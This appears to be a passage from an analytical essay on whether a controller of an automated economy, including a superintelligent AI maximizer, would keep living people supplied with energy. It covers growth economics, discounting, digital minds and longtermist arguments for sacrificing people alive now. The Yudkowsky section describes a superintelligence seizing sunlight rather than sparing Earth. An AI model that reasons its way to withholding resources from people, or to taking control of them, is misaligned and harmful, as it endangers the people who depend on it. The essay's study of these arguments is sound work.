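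Feldman and Mahalanobis also assumed that there would always be enough workers for the new machines. That has usually been false beyond the early years of industrialization, but it could become true if robots did the work. A controller whose factories make robots would then face Feldman's choice directly, and have to decide how many robots should build more robots and how many should grow food.

### Growth with limits

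The economist Tyler Cowen makes a case for growth that ordinary citizens might accept. *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) gives nearly top priority to the highest rate of growth a society can sustain. Cowen measures growth by a broad notion of wealth that includes leisure and the state of the environment, so working people to exhaustion would not count as success. Much of his argument rests on compounding. An extra percentage point of growth is hardly noticeable in one year, but after a century it makes a society about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. Cowen (2007) had already stressed in the University of Chicago Law Review how far a gap in welfare widens over a hundred years.

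Cowen adds that growth does not justify violating people's rights, by which he means firm rules such as the one against killing innocent people. These would stop a controller from seizing land by force or working people to death. They might not stop her from switching off heating that she owns and supplies, because that would be a refusal to help, which few theories of rights treat as severely as an attack. Cowen also thinks that societies should redistribute wealth to the poor only as far as doing so raises sustainable growth. That justifies a good deal of spending on health and schools today, because healthy and educated people produce more, but it might justify almost none in an economy that ran without workers.

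### Are the saving rates a reason to discount?

Many economists take the enormous saving rates as evidence that something is wrong with the assumptions, and most of them blame the refusal to discount. The Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow made this argument in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995). Suppose only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up yields a tiny benefit to every later generation. Without discounting, the benefits to infinitely many generations outweigh any finite loss, so however much the first generation gives up, it should give up more. In the ordinary case, where every generation can invest, published estimates put *η* at 1.5 or less, which implies saving two-thirds of income or more. Arrow thought it morally unacceptable to ask this of any generation and concluded that the discount rate must be positive,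 at about 1 per cent.

Discounting future wellbeing lowers the saving rate less than it might seem to. With a return of 5 per cent and *η* at 1.5, a discount rate of 1 per cent lowers the saving rate only from 67 to 53 per cent. Lowering it to 25 per cent would take a discount rate of a little over 3 per cent. At that rate, a person's wellbeing a century from now would count for about a twenty-third as much as ours.

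Arrow's second argument doesn't rely on the arithmetic. He held that we have a moral obligation to treat all generations alike, but that nobody has to comply with it fully, because people also have obligations to themselves. Each generation may therefore give its own interests extra weight. This defends people who decline to make a sacrifice, but not a controller who imposes one on others, since she would be requiring them to give up the extra weight Arrow lets them put on their own interests. The economist Peter Bauer, whose view Koopmans presents alongside his own, wanted to leave the balance between generations to people's decisions about saving. His approach would protect the city well, provided its people still had incomes of their own.

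The dispute became public after Stern's review of the economics of climate change for the British government, published in 2006, used a discount rate of only 0.1 per cent a year. Stern justified that rate by the chance that humanity might not survive, which at 0.1 per cent a year comes to about 10 per cent in a century. Dasgupta called the implied saving rate of 98 per cent "outlandish", and Nordhaus attacked the low discount rate, but other economists defended it. Quiggin (2007), in *Discounting the future, yet again*, argued that because generations overlap, a planner who counts people for less the later they are born must also discriminate between people alive at the same time, counting a baby for less than its grandmother. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, took Ramsey's side against Koopmans and Arrow.

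Discounting also has bad consequences. Dasgupta points to a model in which production depends on both machines and an exhaustible resource such as oil. If the planner discounts at any positive rate, consumption eventually dwindles to nothing, whereas without discounting it can keep growing indefinitely.

The alarming figures also depend heavily on the assumption that output stays proportional to capital. Today it doesn't, because extra machines need workers to run them and each one adds less than the last. In a standard model where owners of capital receive a third of all income, a planner with *δ* at 0 and *η* at 1 would eventually save about a third of income, and some countries already save more. This answers the objection to Stern's discount rate fairly well for the economy of the early twenty-first century. The answer would be much weaker if machines could replace workers almost everywhere,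 because output would then be nearly proportional to capital.

Automation could also raise the return on investment, and discounting reduces saving less when returns are high. With Nordhaus's values, a planner saves 40 per cent at a return of 5 per cent but 90 per cent at a return of 30 per cent. The sacrifice would be shorter at the higher return, because consumption would pass the level possible without saving in under nine years. But a person can't go nine years without heating or medicine, and the formula doesn't account for that unless *η* becomes very large when people are poor.

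For this reason, some economists prefer to keep *δ* near zero and raise *η*. Shiell objects that discounting disadvantages future generations simply because they come later, and he would rather make the planner more averse to inequality. Early generations are usually poorer, so the planner asks them to give up less. In the extreme case, she cares only about the worst-off generation, and nobody saves more than it takes to keep capital per person constant. Shiell doubts that even the first generation would want that, because its members would probably like their children to live better than they did.

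Raising *η* also changes how a planner should distribute resources within a generation. Setting *η* = 4 lowers the saving rate to a familiar 25 per cent, but it implies that an extra dollar does 10,000 times as much good for one person as for another with ten times the income. A planner who adopts that value to spare the present generation from heavy saving must, to be consistent, also take resources from the rich to heat the homes of the poor. A controller who wants as many galaxies as possible can avoid this conclusion, because she values galaxies rather than anyone's consumption, and values the billionth as much as the first.

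## What would it cost a maximizer to keep everyone well off?

A controller who values galaxies or happy minds, and values the billionth as much as the first, has to take the energy for heating a city from her project. Keeping every living person comfortable would take about two ten-trillionths of the Sun's output. She could also accurately describe that energy as more than two trillion lives she will never create.

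### Watts and minds

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If each of 8.2 billion people used a steady ten kilowatts, roughly what the average American uses today for heating, transport, industry and everything else, together they would use 8.2 × 10¹³ watts, or about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output. A more generous maximizer could leave people all the sunlight that falls on Earth. Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight 6,400 kilometres in radius, at a distance where the light has spread over a sphere 150 million kilometres in radius. It therefore receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, some 2,000 times the energy in everyone's ten kilowatts.

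Someone who wants as many happy minds as possible would start from the same amount of power. Under Bostrom's assumptions, one star could support 10²⁵ digital minds, which is 38 watts per mind for the Sun.

| What people keep | Power (watts) | Share of the Sun's output | Digital minds it could run | Minds per living person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 watts each, what a human body runs on | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2.6 |
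| 10 kilowatts each | 8.2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.2 × 10¹² | 260 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 550,000 |

Nobody could live on 100 watts of sunlight, because crops capture only a little of the light that falls on them. The ten kilowatts is a guess at how much a person would need to live comfortably.

The numbers of minds are much less certain than the power figures. *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* (2026), a study of how fast an automated economy could grow, reports that a current server with eight AI chips performs about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and draws about 12 kilowatts. It assumes that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match a human brain, so the server could run 30 minds at 400 watts each, and one person's ten kilowatts would run only 25. But that brain estimate is a hundredth of Bostrom's, so if a star's computers were as efficient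 as he supposes, ten kilowatts would run 26,000 minds instead of 260.

Suppose the controller values each living person as much as *k* digital minds. On Bostrom's figures, she will supply the ten kilowatts only if *k* is above 260. A total utilitarian who thinks the digital lives are as good as ours sets *k* at 1, so she will refuse. The weight the controller would need to give humanity's comfort is only two ten-trillionths of her values, but that amounts to counting each of us as 260 digital minds. Pointing out how small the weight is will therefore persuade only people who already give the living that much priority, as most people probably do.

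### The first years

When the controller takes over, she has only today's mines, factories and power stations on Earth, which holds about half the mass of the four rocky planets. She can't yet collect the Sun's output, so whatever people use in those early years comes out of a much smaller total, and the loss compounds.

Suppose a maximizer's output doubles every year if she reinvests all of it, but she sets aside a fixed upkeep for people equal to half of today's output. Only the other half can grow. After one year, output is 1.5 times today's instead of 2 times. After two years it is 2.5 times instead of 4, and after ten it is about 512 instead of 1,024. From then on, her economy stays about one doubling behind where it would have been, so the upkeep delays her by about a year in total.

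If the upkeep takes a share *c* of today's output, the delay is log₂(1/(1 − *c*)) doubling times. By Bostrom's estimate, a year's delay is about as bad to a total utilitarian as a one-in-a-billion increase in the risk of catastrophe, so lowering that risk by about *n* in a billion would make up for a delay of *n* years.

| Upkeep as a share of today's output | Delay, if output doubles every year | Fall in existential risk that repays it |
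|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3 weeks | 1 in 17 billion |
| 10% | 8 weeks | 1 in 7 billion |
| 50% | 1 year | 1 in 1 billion |
| 80% | 2.3 years | 1 in 430 million |

The 4 per cent is the cost of everyone's basics in Forethought's illustrative $100 trillion economy, and the 80 per cent is roughly what people consume now. A controller who kept everyone at today's living standards would gain overall if doing so lowered the chance of a ruinous revolt, war or act of sabotage by one in 430 million. Nobody can measure political risk that finely, but it is hard to believe that feeding a population lowers it by less than that.

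The maximizer might think that sharing makes people more dangerous, since those with fuel and money can organise against her. By the same arithmetic, she would then withhold, because even a tiny rise in risk outweighs the year she loses or saves. The argument protects people only while they can still cause trouble and would cause less if they were comfortable.

The delay happens only once because the upkeep stays fixed. If people received a constant share of output instead, the maximizer would fall further behind with every doubling. An economy that doubled every 20 months would take 73 years to grow from today's energy use to the Sun's whole output, compared with 44 years for one that doubled every 12 months, assuming anything could grow that fast for that long. Even so, a total utilitarian would consider the 29-year delay only as bad as a three-in-a-hundred-million increase in the risk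 of catastrophe.

A comfortable upkeep is also out of reach at the start. Giving everyone on Earth what a rich American has now would take more than ten times today's physical output, so she would have to grow her economy first. If she waited until output was 128 times today's, an upkeep of ten times today's output would delay her by about six weeks. Waiting another year would always shorten the delay slightly, so a maximizer would have a reason to keep putting off the upkeep, much as the planner in Koopmans's paradox kept putting off her splurge. But once output was 128 times today's, another year of poverty for eight billion people would save her only three weeks.

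### How fast could an automated economy grow?

The figure of ten times today's output and the 20-month doubling time come from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder used US government tables of what each industry buys from every other to calculate how fast mines, factories and power stations could make more of themselves. He assumed that machines replace all workers and that production methods stay as they were in 2017. He found that output could double roughly every year, and estimated 20 months for an economy that reinvests half of what it makes.

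*Part 1* of the longer study gives the detail behind such estimates. If all output is reinvested, its fastest sustainable doubling time is 1.2 years with plants running at the level manufacturers report they could reach in an emergency, or nine months with plants that never stop. When people consume a share chosen by a version of Ramsey's rule, these doubling times rise to 2.2 years and 1.2 years. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on the same subject, reaches a similar rate by another route. It argues that AI directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, after which robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. During that first stage the controller would still need workers, so she would have a practical reason to keep many people healthy in the years when their upkeep cost her most.

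Today's economy could not start at those speeds, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI industrial explosion, part 2* models the transition sector by sector while keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. Machinery and metals double within months. Energy is the slowest of the important sectors, taking 4.3 years to double at present working hours and 2.4 years if plants run day and night. The next doubling takes less than two years.

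These results imply a smaller gain from austerity. In the model, reinvesting more than about 70 per cent of output doesn't speed up growth, because the economy can't build machine factories any faster. If new plants take half a year to come into use, energy output first doubles in 4.1 years at the highest useful rate of saving, in 4.3 years if people save half, and in 5.3 years if they save 30 per cent. Demolishing shops, offices and houses for their materials saves a few months at most, partly because houses are little use for building factories. Making people wait for cars and other durable goods has a negligible effect.

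However, the model can't show what a controller would gain by pushing people below today's standard of living, because its constraints rule that out. Without those constraints, city residents would probably be among the first to lose out, since energy is the scarcest input and heating a city uses it directly.

Other researchers doubt that growth would be so fast. The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, that "weak links" would slow a growth explosion. If some tasks improve slowly and everything else depends on them, progress elsewhere adds little to the total. Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before workers became scarce, because people freed from the other nineteen could move to that one. Trammell and Korinek also conclude that fully automating production would raise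 growth dramatically. But robot production would have to expand greatly to match *Part 2*, which has more than 20 million robots at work by about the fourth year. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the average doubling time for robot production at about three years, and finds that the supply of precision gears limits humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year.

Slower growth would lengthen the delay without changing the utilitarian's decision. If output took ten years to double, spending half of today's output on upkeep would delay her by ten years, and lowering the risk by one in a hundred million would make up for that.

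Keeping the climate liveable could delay a maximizer more than feeding everyone. Binder expects that, at today's costs, an economy that built solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead of burning coal and gas would take closer to two years than one to double. That delay would recur at every doubling for as long as clean power remained the slower way to grow, whereas a fixed upkeep would delay the maximizer only once.

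### Sharing with minds that can use more

Keeping everyone comfortable takes a fixed amount of resources only if "everyone" means today's 8.2 billion people or not many more. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider what happens when those with a claim on resources can copy themselves. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans do, and they identify many ways a digital mind could become one.

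A digital mind could live on much less energy than a person, or think thousands of times as fast, so that a calendar year contained thousands of years of experience. Its designers could leave out boredom and give it pleasures as intense as the worst human pain. It could have wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. Which of these features matter depends on one's theory of wellbeing, but low energy use and fast copying matter under almost any theory that gives such minds moral standing.

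Shulman and Bostrom apply this to a basic income paid to people whose work AI has taken over. If digital minds also qualify and multiply quickly, an equal payment must shrink towards the cost of running one of them, which is too little to keep a human alive. Giving the money to whoever benefits most from it would not help humans either, because the amount that buys one person a day of life might buy a digital mind a year. Ordinary commitments to equal treatment and free reproduction are enough to produce this result, even if nobody tries to maximize anything.

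"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, or giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. A total utilitarian would find the split about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary people might find it more than 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because the total would be so large. If the total were the Sun's output alone, 0.01 per cent would give each living person 4.6 trillion watts, nearly a quarter of the power humanity uses now.

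The split is a good deal for anyone who isn't sure of winning. If a total utilitarian expects to get either everything or nothing without a deal, she should accept a guaranteed 99.99 per cent unless she is more than 99.99 per cent sure of winning. If people asked only for the sunlight that falls on Earth, she should accept even if she saw only a one-in-two-billion chance of losing. But a controller who has already won faces no such risk. If she gave up the 0.01 per cent, she would run 10²¹ fewer digital minds around the Sun alone.

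Shulman and Bostrom think that describing a good division of resources is much easier than making it last, because humans would have to keep their share while outnumbered by a varied population of faster digital minds. One idea is to create a majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement and will build the same wish into their successors. Another is to regulate copying. If humans could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, they say, governments would surely ration births or ask parents to post a bond, so it might be fair to limit digital reproduction in the same way. It is harder to say whether anyone may design minds to consent to a smaller claim on resources for themselves.

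Under Forethought's division of the universe, ordinary people keep the Milky Way and total utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, so the maximizer gives up an even smaller share. The Milky Way is one of 20 billion reachable galaxies on Ord's count. Since three slip out of reach each year, giving up one loses about as much as four months' delay. The absolute loss is again immense, because the Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, which at Bostrom's rate could run 10³⁶ minds.

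The groups can make such a deal because they want different things, and Forethought describes several differences that would remain even with advanced technology. Some people value our solar system more than distant ones. Some want resources soon, to benefit people now alive, while others don't care when they get them. Living people could therefore give up claims to remote galaxies in return for security during their lifetimes, though in the first years they would be asking for resources when a fast-growing economy needs them most.

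When people bargain also matters. If everyone bargained now, many people might be nearly satisfied with good housing, health and safety, which take few resources on this scale. If they waited until they were very rich, those needs would already be met, and their remaining wants could be as endless as the utilitarian's.

### Abundance without goodwill

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the solar system's size is no reason to expect a superintelligent AI to leave us alone. If such an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would have to leave a gap for Earth to get any ordinary sunlight, and so give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he gives as $170 billion,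 for $77.18. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send it to a stranger for no reason. He might spend $77 on a biscuit "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky's point is that whether he spends the money depends almost entirely on what he wants, and very little on how rich he is.

Yudkowsky also considers whether humans could trade for the sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the labour the more productive country needs for its hot dogs and buns from 26 hours to 25, and the other country's from 50 to 45. But the example assumes that both countries continue to exist. Horses could still pull loads after lorries arrived, yet the work of many was no longer worth the cost of their feed. If a person using ten kilowatts can offer the controller less than a machine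 using the same ten kilowatts, the controller does better to take the power back.

Yudkowsky also gives a reason to doubt that AIs would remain content with a few gigawatts. A company that built such an AI would regard it as a failure and build a more ambitious one. Even a lazy AI might find it easiest to make a tireless servant. Similarly, a human controller with modest wants might tell her AI systems to increase the value of her holdings as much as possible, without saying when to stop.

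Yudkowsky's argument shows that an abundance of resources gives nobody a reason to share them, but not that whoever controls them would lack such a reason. He acknowledges this when he notes that 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth, would keep every human body running if something wanted to. He thinks nobody yet knows how to build that wish into a machine. A human controller would usually already want to keep other people alive, though that wish may be weak or limited to a few. Spread over a billion strangers, it may be far too weak to make the controller value each of them above 260 possible minds.

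### Rivals who want everything

Two groups with linear goals can gain from a deal if some single use of resources serves both. Forethought's example is a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which would please people who care only for bliss and people who care mainly for wisdom. Suppose the two groups control equal shares. If each keeps its half, each gets half the value it would get from controlling everything. Pooling their resources is better for both only if the shared use gives each group more than half the value of its own favourite use. Forethought expects that linear groups will rarely find such a use, because each will want something very specific.

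Similar groups may find it harder to agree than dissimilar ones. Two people who both prize worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer someone who mainly wants to protect nature. Similarly, two utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best may each regard the other's galaxies as almost wasted. People who want comfortable lives on Earth could easily reach a deal with either, but if the two rivals already hold everything, neither needs their agreement.

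Threats could make matters worse than having no deal. Forethought imagines Alice, who doesn't care about animals, extorting resources from Bob, who does, by threatening to mistreat large numbers of them. Rivals could similarly extort a controller who cared about living people. If suffering takes few resources to produce, or counts for more than happiness, using even a small share of resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the future's value. Groups with better intentions could lose much of what they own because they are less inclined to make threats themselves. Forethought hopes that superintelligence could enable iron-clad contracts, but doubts that every side would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, and admits that it hasn't studied the problem closely.

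Keeping everyone well off takes more from a maximizer that is racing a rival. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* asked who would buy all the goods in an economy that kept doubling, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Another replied that there is no limit to what can be spent on an arms race or on remaking the world to fit an ideology. The first reader thought these were special cases, but *Part 1* predicts that competition will push saving up. If two countries start level and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has twice the output of the second after two years, and the gap keeps widening. Binder estimates that a two-year head start would mean four times the production.

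A controller who expects the larger economy to win everything could lose far more by falling behind than the one-billionth of the future's value that Bostrom attributes to a year's delay. Suppose that supporting her people raises her chance of defeat by one percentage point, and that she regards the future her rival would build as worthless. Supporting them then loses her, in expectation, a hundredth of everything she wants, ten million times as much as a year's delay would.

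This reason for austerity is strong against today's level of consumption but weak against providing only the basics. If a controller spends a fixed share *c* of today's output on people and her rival spends nothing, the rival's economy ends up 1/(1 − *c*) times the size of hers. Today's consumption, at 80 per cent, would leave the rival five times as large, which could well decide a war. Basics, at 4 per cent, would leave it only 4 per cent larger. Other decisions matter far more than that. In *Part 1*, running plants without a break, instead of at their emergency level, raises the growth rate by about 60 per cent. A controller who let people starve to win such a race would gain an advantage smaller than the uncertainty in her own production figures.

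Two rivals could also agree to give their people the same upkeep, which would leave their relative strength unchanged, and the delay would be their only loss. Each would need to be able to inspect the other's economy. They would also have to worry about everyone else. Binder, discussing a ban on the robots themselves, points out that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and that the profits would tempt some country to build it.

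## Does impartial ethics permit sacrificing people alive now?

A controller who can easily afford to heat a city of a million people may still ask whether morality requires her to. Impartial ethics, which counts everyone's wellbeing equally, might seem certain to require it. But people who could live in the future also have wellbeing, and counting theirs equally leads to a strong argument for letting the city go cold:

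1. One outcome is better than another if it contains more wellbeing, added up over everyone who ever lives.
2. A person's wellbeing counts the same wherever and whenever she lives.
3. Far more people could live in the future than are alive now.
4. What people do now can predictably raise the chance that those future people will exist and live well.
5. A chance of a good outcome is worth the value of the outcome multiplied by its probability.
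6. Anyone may do whatever has the best expected outcome.
7. Therefore, anyone may impose a large loss on people alive now in return for a small improvement in the prospects of the future.

In *Moral demands and the far future*, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen uses a cautious estimate that counts only people on Earth. If a billion people are alive at any time over the next billion years, there will be about 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, the controller could let everyone in the city die if that lowered the risk by more than a hundred-millionth of a percentage point.

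### People who might never exist

Someone with a person-affecting view rejects the first premise. On Bostrom's figures, one person's power could run 260 digital minds, but she sees no loss in never creating them, so the controller's most direct motive disappears.

Person-affecting views have trouble with ordinary choices about who will exist. Suppose a woman can have a child now, whose life will be good but limited by illness, or wait a few months and have a different, healthier child. On a narrow person-affecting view, she has no reason to wait, because waiting would not benefit the first child, who would never be born. On a wide view, the second child's better life counts in favour of waiting. Elliott Thornley argues in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* that narrow views give implausible verdicts in one variation on this case and wide views do so in another. If he is right,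 every person-affecting view has an unwelcome result, though a defender might find that result easier to accept than the death of a city.

Many people believe that there is no reason to create someone who would be happy but a strong reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable. The far future still matters on this view. Mogensen applies the asymmetry to infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills children after great suffering and affects about one newborn in 320,000 in the United States. Among 10¹⁶ future people, that rate would mean more than 30 billion cases. Lowering the rate by a few hundred-thousandths of a percentage point would spare more children than there are people alive today. A controller who accepted the asymmetry might therefore cut the heating to prevent future misery, though never to create blissful minds.

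Averaging wellbeing instead of adding it up doesn't avoid the problem either. Mogensen imagines that a trillion people will ever live, each with a lifetime wellbeing of 10, except for 1,000 who will have 0 unless someone cures them. Curing them adds 10,000 units. Raising the wellbeing of the 900 billion people still to be born by 1 per cent adds 90 billion units, so a slightly more than one in ten million chance of doing that is worth more than the cure.

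On a more protective, anti-aggregative view, many small benefits cannot add up to outweigh one person's life. Suppose that cutting the heating would kill a resident and lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. Her complaint is that she will die. Each possible future person can complain only of losing a one-in-a-million chance of existing, and on this view no number of such complaints outweighs hers. Heikkinen argues that defenders of strong longtermism would do better to attack these views directly than to try to accommodate them. One serious argument against such views is that they can also forbid small risks to a few people for the sake of very large benefits to everyone else.

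### Counting later people for less

Rejecting the second premise, that time makes no difference, gives the city only a limited defence. Discounting future wellbeing at 1 per cent a year would greatly weaken the case for sacrifice. But Mogensen calculates that at this rate, sparing one living person a one-in-a-million risk of death would be worth as much as preventing the deaths of four million billion people 5,000 years from now. Hayden Wilkinson notes in *How to neglect the long term* that philosophers from Henry Sidgwick to Derek Parfit have rejected this kind of discounting.

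A better reason for partiality is the relationship between the controller and the residents. They depend on her for heat, as patients depend on a hospital, and she may have encouraged them to. Many people think such ties create obligations that she doesn't have to strangers in the year 7000. But relying on partiality is risky, because a controller can just as easily be partial to her own family or nation.

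### Is the expected future really so large?

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that the expected value of humanity's future need not be vast, even if that future could be. Suppose the risk of extinction is the same, *r*, in every century, and each century that people survive is worth *v*. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. A controller who removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so she gains *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Eliminating all of this century's risk would therefore be worth only as much as one more century of human life, and halving it would be worth half a century. That is still a great deal, but it would not justify most of the sacrifices in Mogensen's arithmetic. Mogensen makes the related point that people have less reason to reduce extinction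 risk now if their successors will be reckless.

The result depends on the risk staying high. If it fell after this century to one in a million per century, surviving would be worth about a million centuries, and one percentage point of extra survival would be worth 10,000. Someone who gave this fall in risk only a 1 per cent chance would still value that percentage point at about 100 centuries. Wilkinson finds Richard Chappell's reply to Thorstad persuasive. The Effective Altruism Forum post *strong longtermism is simply correct* gives a more extreme version of the reply, based on the mean size of the future rather than the most likely size. A credence of one in 10¹⁶ that 10⁵⁶ people will live is enough for an expected 10⁴⁰ people.

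A controller who believes that she lives at the decisive moment in history will find sacrifice easier to justify. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that the present is not such a moment. A controller who accepted this could no longer appeal to an emergency, but she might have another reason to withhold resources from people alive now. If the best opportunities to help lie centuries ahead, she should invest now and spend later. At 5 per cent a year, one dollar becomes about $17,000 in two centuries.

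### Not knowing what will help

Nobody can foresee most of the long-run effects of their actions. A driver who stops for a pedestrian changes when the pedestrian gets home, and so perhaps which children the family has, with consequences for centuries. Such effects seem as likely to be good as bad, so it is reasonable to ignore them. Greaves and MacAskill call this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness and think it is harmless.

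The controller's case is harder, because she has particular reasons to expect both good and bad effects. Cutting the heating might pay for defences against pandemics, or it might begin a cruel regime that lasts for millennia. Suppose the evidence shows only that the effect on extinction risk lies between a rise of one in a million and a fall of one in a million. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the result could be anything from ten billion lives lost to ten billion gained. This doesn't justify the sacrifice, but it doesn't clearly forbid it either, because counting the city's million lives as a loss barely moves the range. To reach a verdict, the controller has to decide by the effects she can foresee when she cannot weigh the others, as most people do every day.

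According to Thornley's *Summary* of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill examine five versions of the worry about ignorance and conclude that none undermines their case. They also point out that someone unsure which project works can pay for research or invest the money until she knows more. This is sensible advice for a foundation, but someone without heating needs help before the research is finished.

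The Uehiro Oxford Institute's paper *On the Prospects of Longtermism* bases part of its case on the point that harming people is easier than benefiting them, so accidental effects are more likely to be bad. A controller who deprives a million people of heat risks many such accidents, from epidemics to revolts, for a benefit that depends on her plan going well.

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) accepts that far-future benefits may sometimes outweigh everything else, but suspects that this happens in fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. The probability of very large effects may fall faster than their size grows, good and bad effects may cancel out, and people may never think of the options that would help most. His argument is reassuring about most everyday decisions, but less so about the decisions of someone who commands an economy, which are among the most likely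 to have lasting effects.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Multiplying value by probability, as the fifth premise requires, can let extremely unlikely outcomes determine what to do. If the controller thinks starving her population has a one in 10³⁰ chance of saving the forum post's 10⁴⁰ expected people, the expected gain is ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive. Philosophers call a theory that accepts such trades fanatical. Vaden Masrani, a critic of Greaves and MacAskill, makes a related argument in *against longtermism* that anyone willing to adjust the numbers could use such reasoning to defund any charitable cause.

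However, refusing such trades also leads to trouble. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas set out the problem in a 2021 paper on tiny probabilities and enormous values. Suppose you can save a million lives for certain, and someone offers to swap this for a 99 per cent chance of saving ten million, which looks like an improvement. Each further offer multiplies the number of lives by ten and the probability by 0.99. After a thousand swaps, you have about one chance in 23,000 of saving a number of lives with more than a thousand digits, and you will almost certainly save nobody.

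Suppose you are offered a series of swaps, each of which makes the possible gain ten times larger and cuts its probability by 1 per cent. If you accept every swap, you are fanatical. If you refuse one, you must explain why the same trade was worth making one step earlier. You could also say that each swap is an improvement but the last prospect is no better than the first, which makes your ranking intransitive. Wilkinson defended fanaticism in a 2022 paper because he thinks rejecting it requires judgements that are either inconsistent or absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability.

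Thornley reports that Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most pressing objections to their view. They cite these papers in reply and tentatively conclude that the objection fails. They also argue that the relevant probabilities may not be so small. They use one estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would lower the risk of extinction this century by about one in 2.2 million. For advanced AI, their example is spending $1 billion for a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

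For a controller, this second reply matters most, because someone who runs most of an economy could plausibly change existential risk by a whole percentage point, and few people would call it fanatical to care about a one-in-a-hundred chance. A rule that ignored every probability below one in a million would still permit her to starve people for a protective project that might well work, though not for one with almost no chance of working.

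### Rights, and who bears the cost

Of the premises, ordinary morality most clearly rejects the sixth, that anyone may do whatever has the best expected outcome. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five with his organs. Robert Nozick described rights as side-constraints, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, even a good one. Samuel Scheffler defended a prerogative to give one's own life and projects extra weight. Mogensen discusses both ideas in *Staking Our Future* and argues that someone can accept that far-future effects make an option best without accepting that people ought to choose it.

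To close this gap, Greaves and MacAskill use a principle about high stakes. According to Thornley's summary, if some actions have much better effects than all others, require little personal sacrifice, and violate no serious moral constraint, people should perform one of them. Donating to prevent pandemics clearly meets these conditions.

The principle has a gap in the controller's case because it limits only what the person acting gives up. She stays warm, so she gives up little however much the residents suffer. Only the condition about moral constraints could protect them, and, as with Cowen's rules about rights, she may think that withholding her own electricity violates none. If the residents have a right to heat, through a contract, a law or their need, the principle doesn't require her to cut it off. It doesn't forbid her to either, so their protection has to come from the right itself.

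Theories differ on how firm that right is. Many philosophers who believe in rights are moderates, who think one may violate a right to avert a great enough disaster. Suppose a moderate would allow killing one person to save a million. If she counts expected future lives the same way, a one-in-100-million reduction in extinction risk saves 100 million expected lives on Mogensen's estimate and permits a hundred killings. Moderates can avoid this by refusing to count merely possible people towards the threshold, or by counting only disasters that are likely and near. An absolute right would be simpler, but nearly everything people do carries some small risk of violating someone's rights, so an absolutist also has to say which risks are acceptable.

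Mogensen mainly asks how much morality can demand, and he finds that considering the far future undermines the usual answers. Scheffler's kind of prerogative lets a person count her own wellbeing *k* times as much as a stranger's. Unless *k* is above 100 million, she must give up her life to reduce existential risk by slightly more than a millionth of a percentage point. On Bostrom's larger estimates of the future, *k* would have to exceed 10²⁰. With a *k* that large, she would have no duty to accept even the danger of an ordinary drive to the supermarket to save billions of people for certain, which Mogensen finds incredible.

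Another proposal limits each person's duty to a fair share of what everyone together ought to do. This works for poverty, where each rich person's share would be modest if all of them gave. It fails for saving, where the demands are highest when every generation cooperates, because the wealth is then never squandered and keeps producing benefits.

Like Arrow's appeal to people's obligations to themselves, these limits excuse a resident who keeps her own heating on but do not stop a controller from turning it off. Mogensen's discussion of people in need is more useful here. Utilitarians have long answered the complaint that their theory demands too much by pointing out that other theories burden the poor far more, since they let the rich ignore the needs of the poor. Mogensen argues that this reply fails once future welfare dominates the moral calculation, because utilitarians must then direct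 their help away from people in desperate need. Tyler Cowen has even suggested that there is a utilitarian argument for moving money from the poor to the rich, who earn higher returns on it. Mogensen thinks losing the reply makes utilitarianism less plausible overall, though he knows that others will disagree.

### The comparison with earlier utopias

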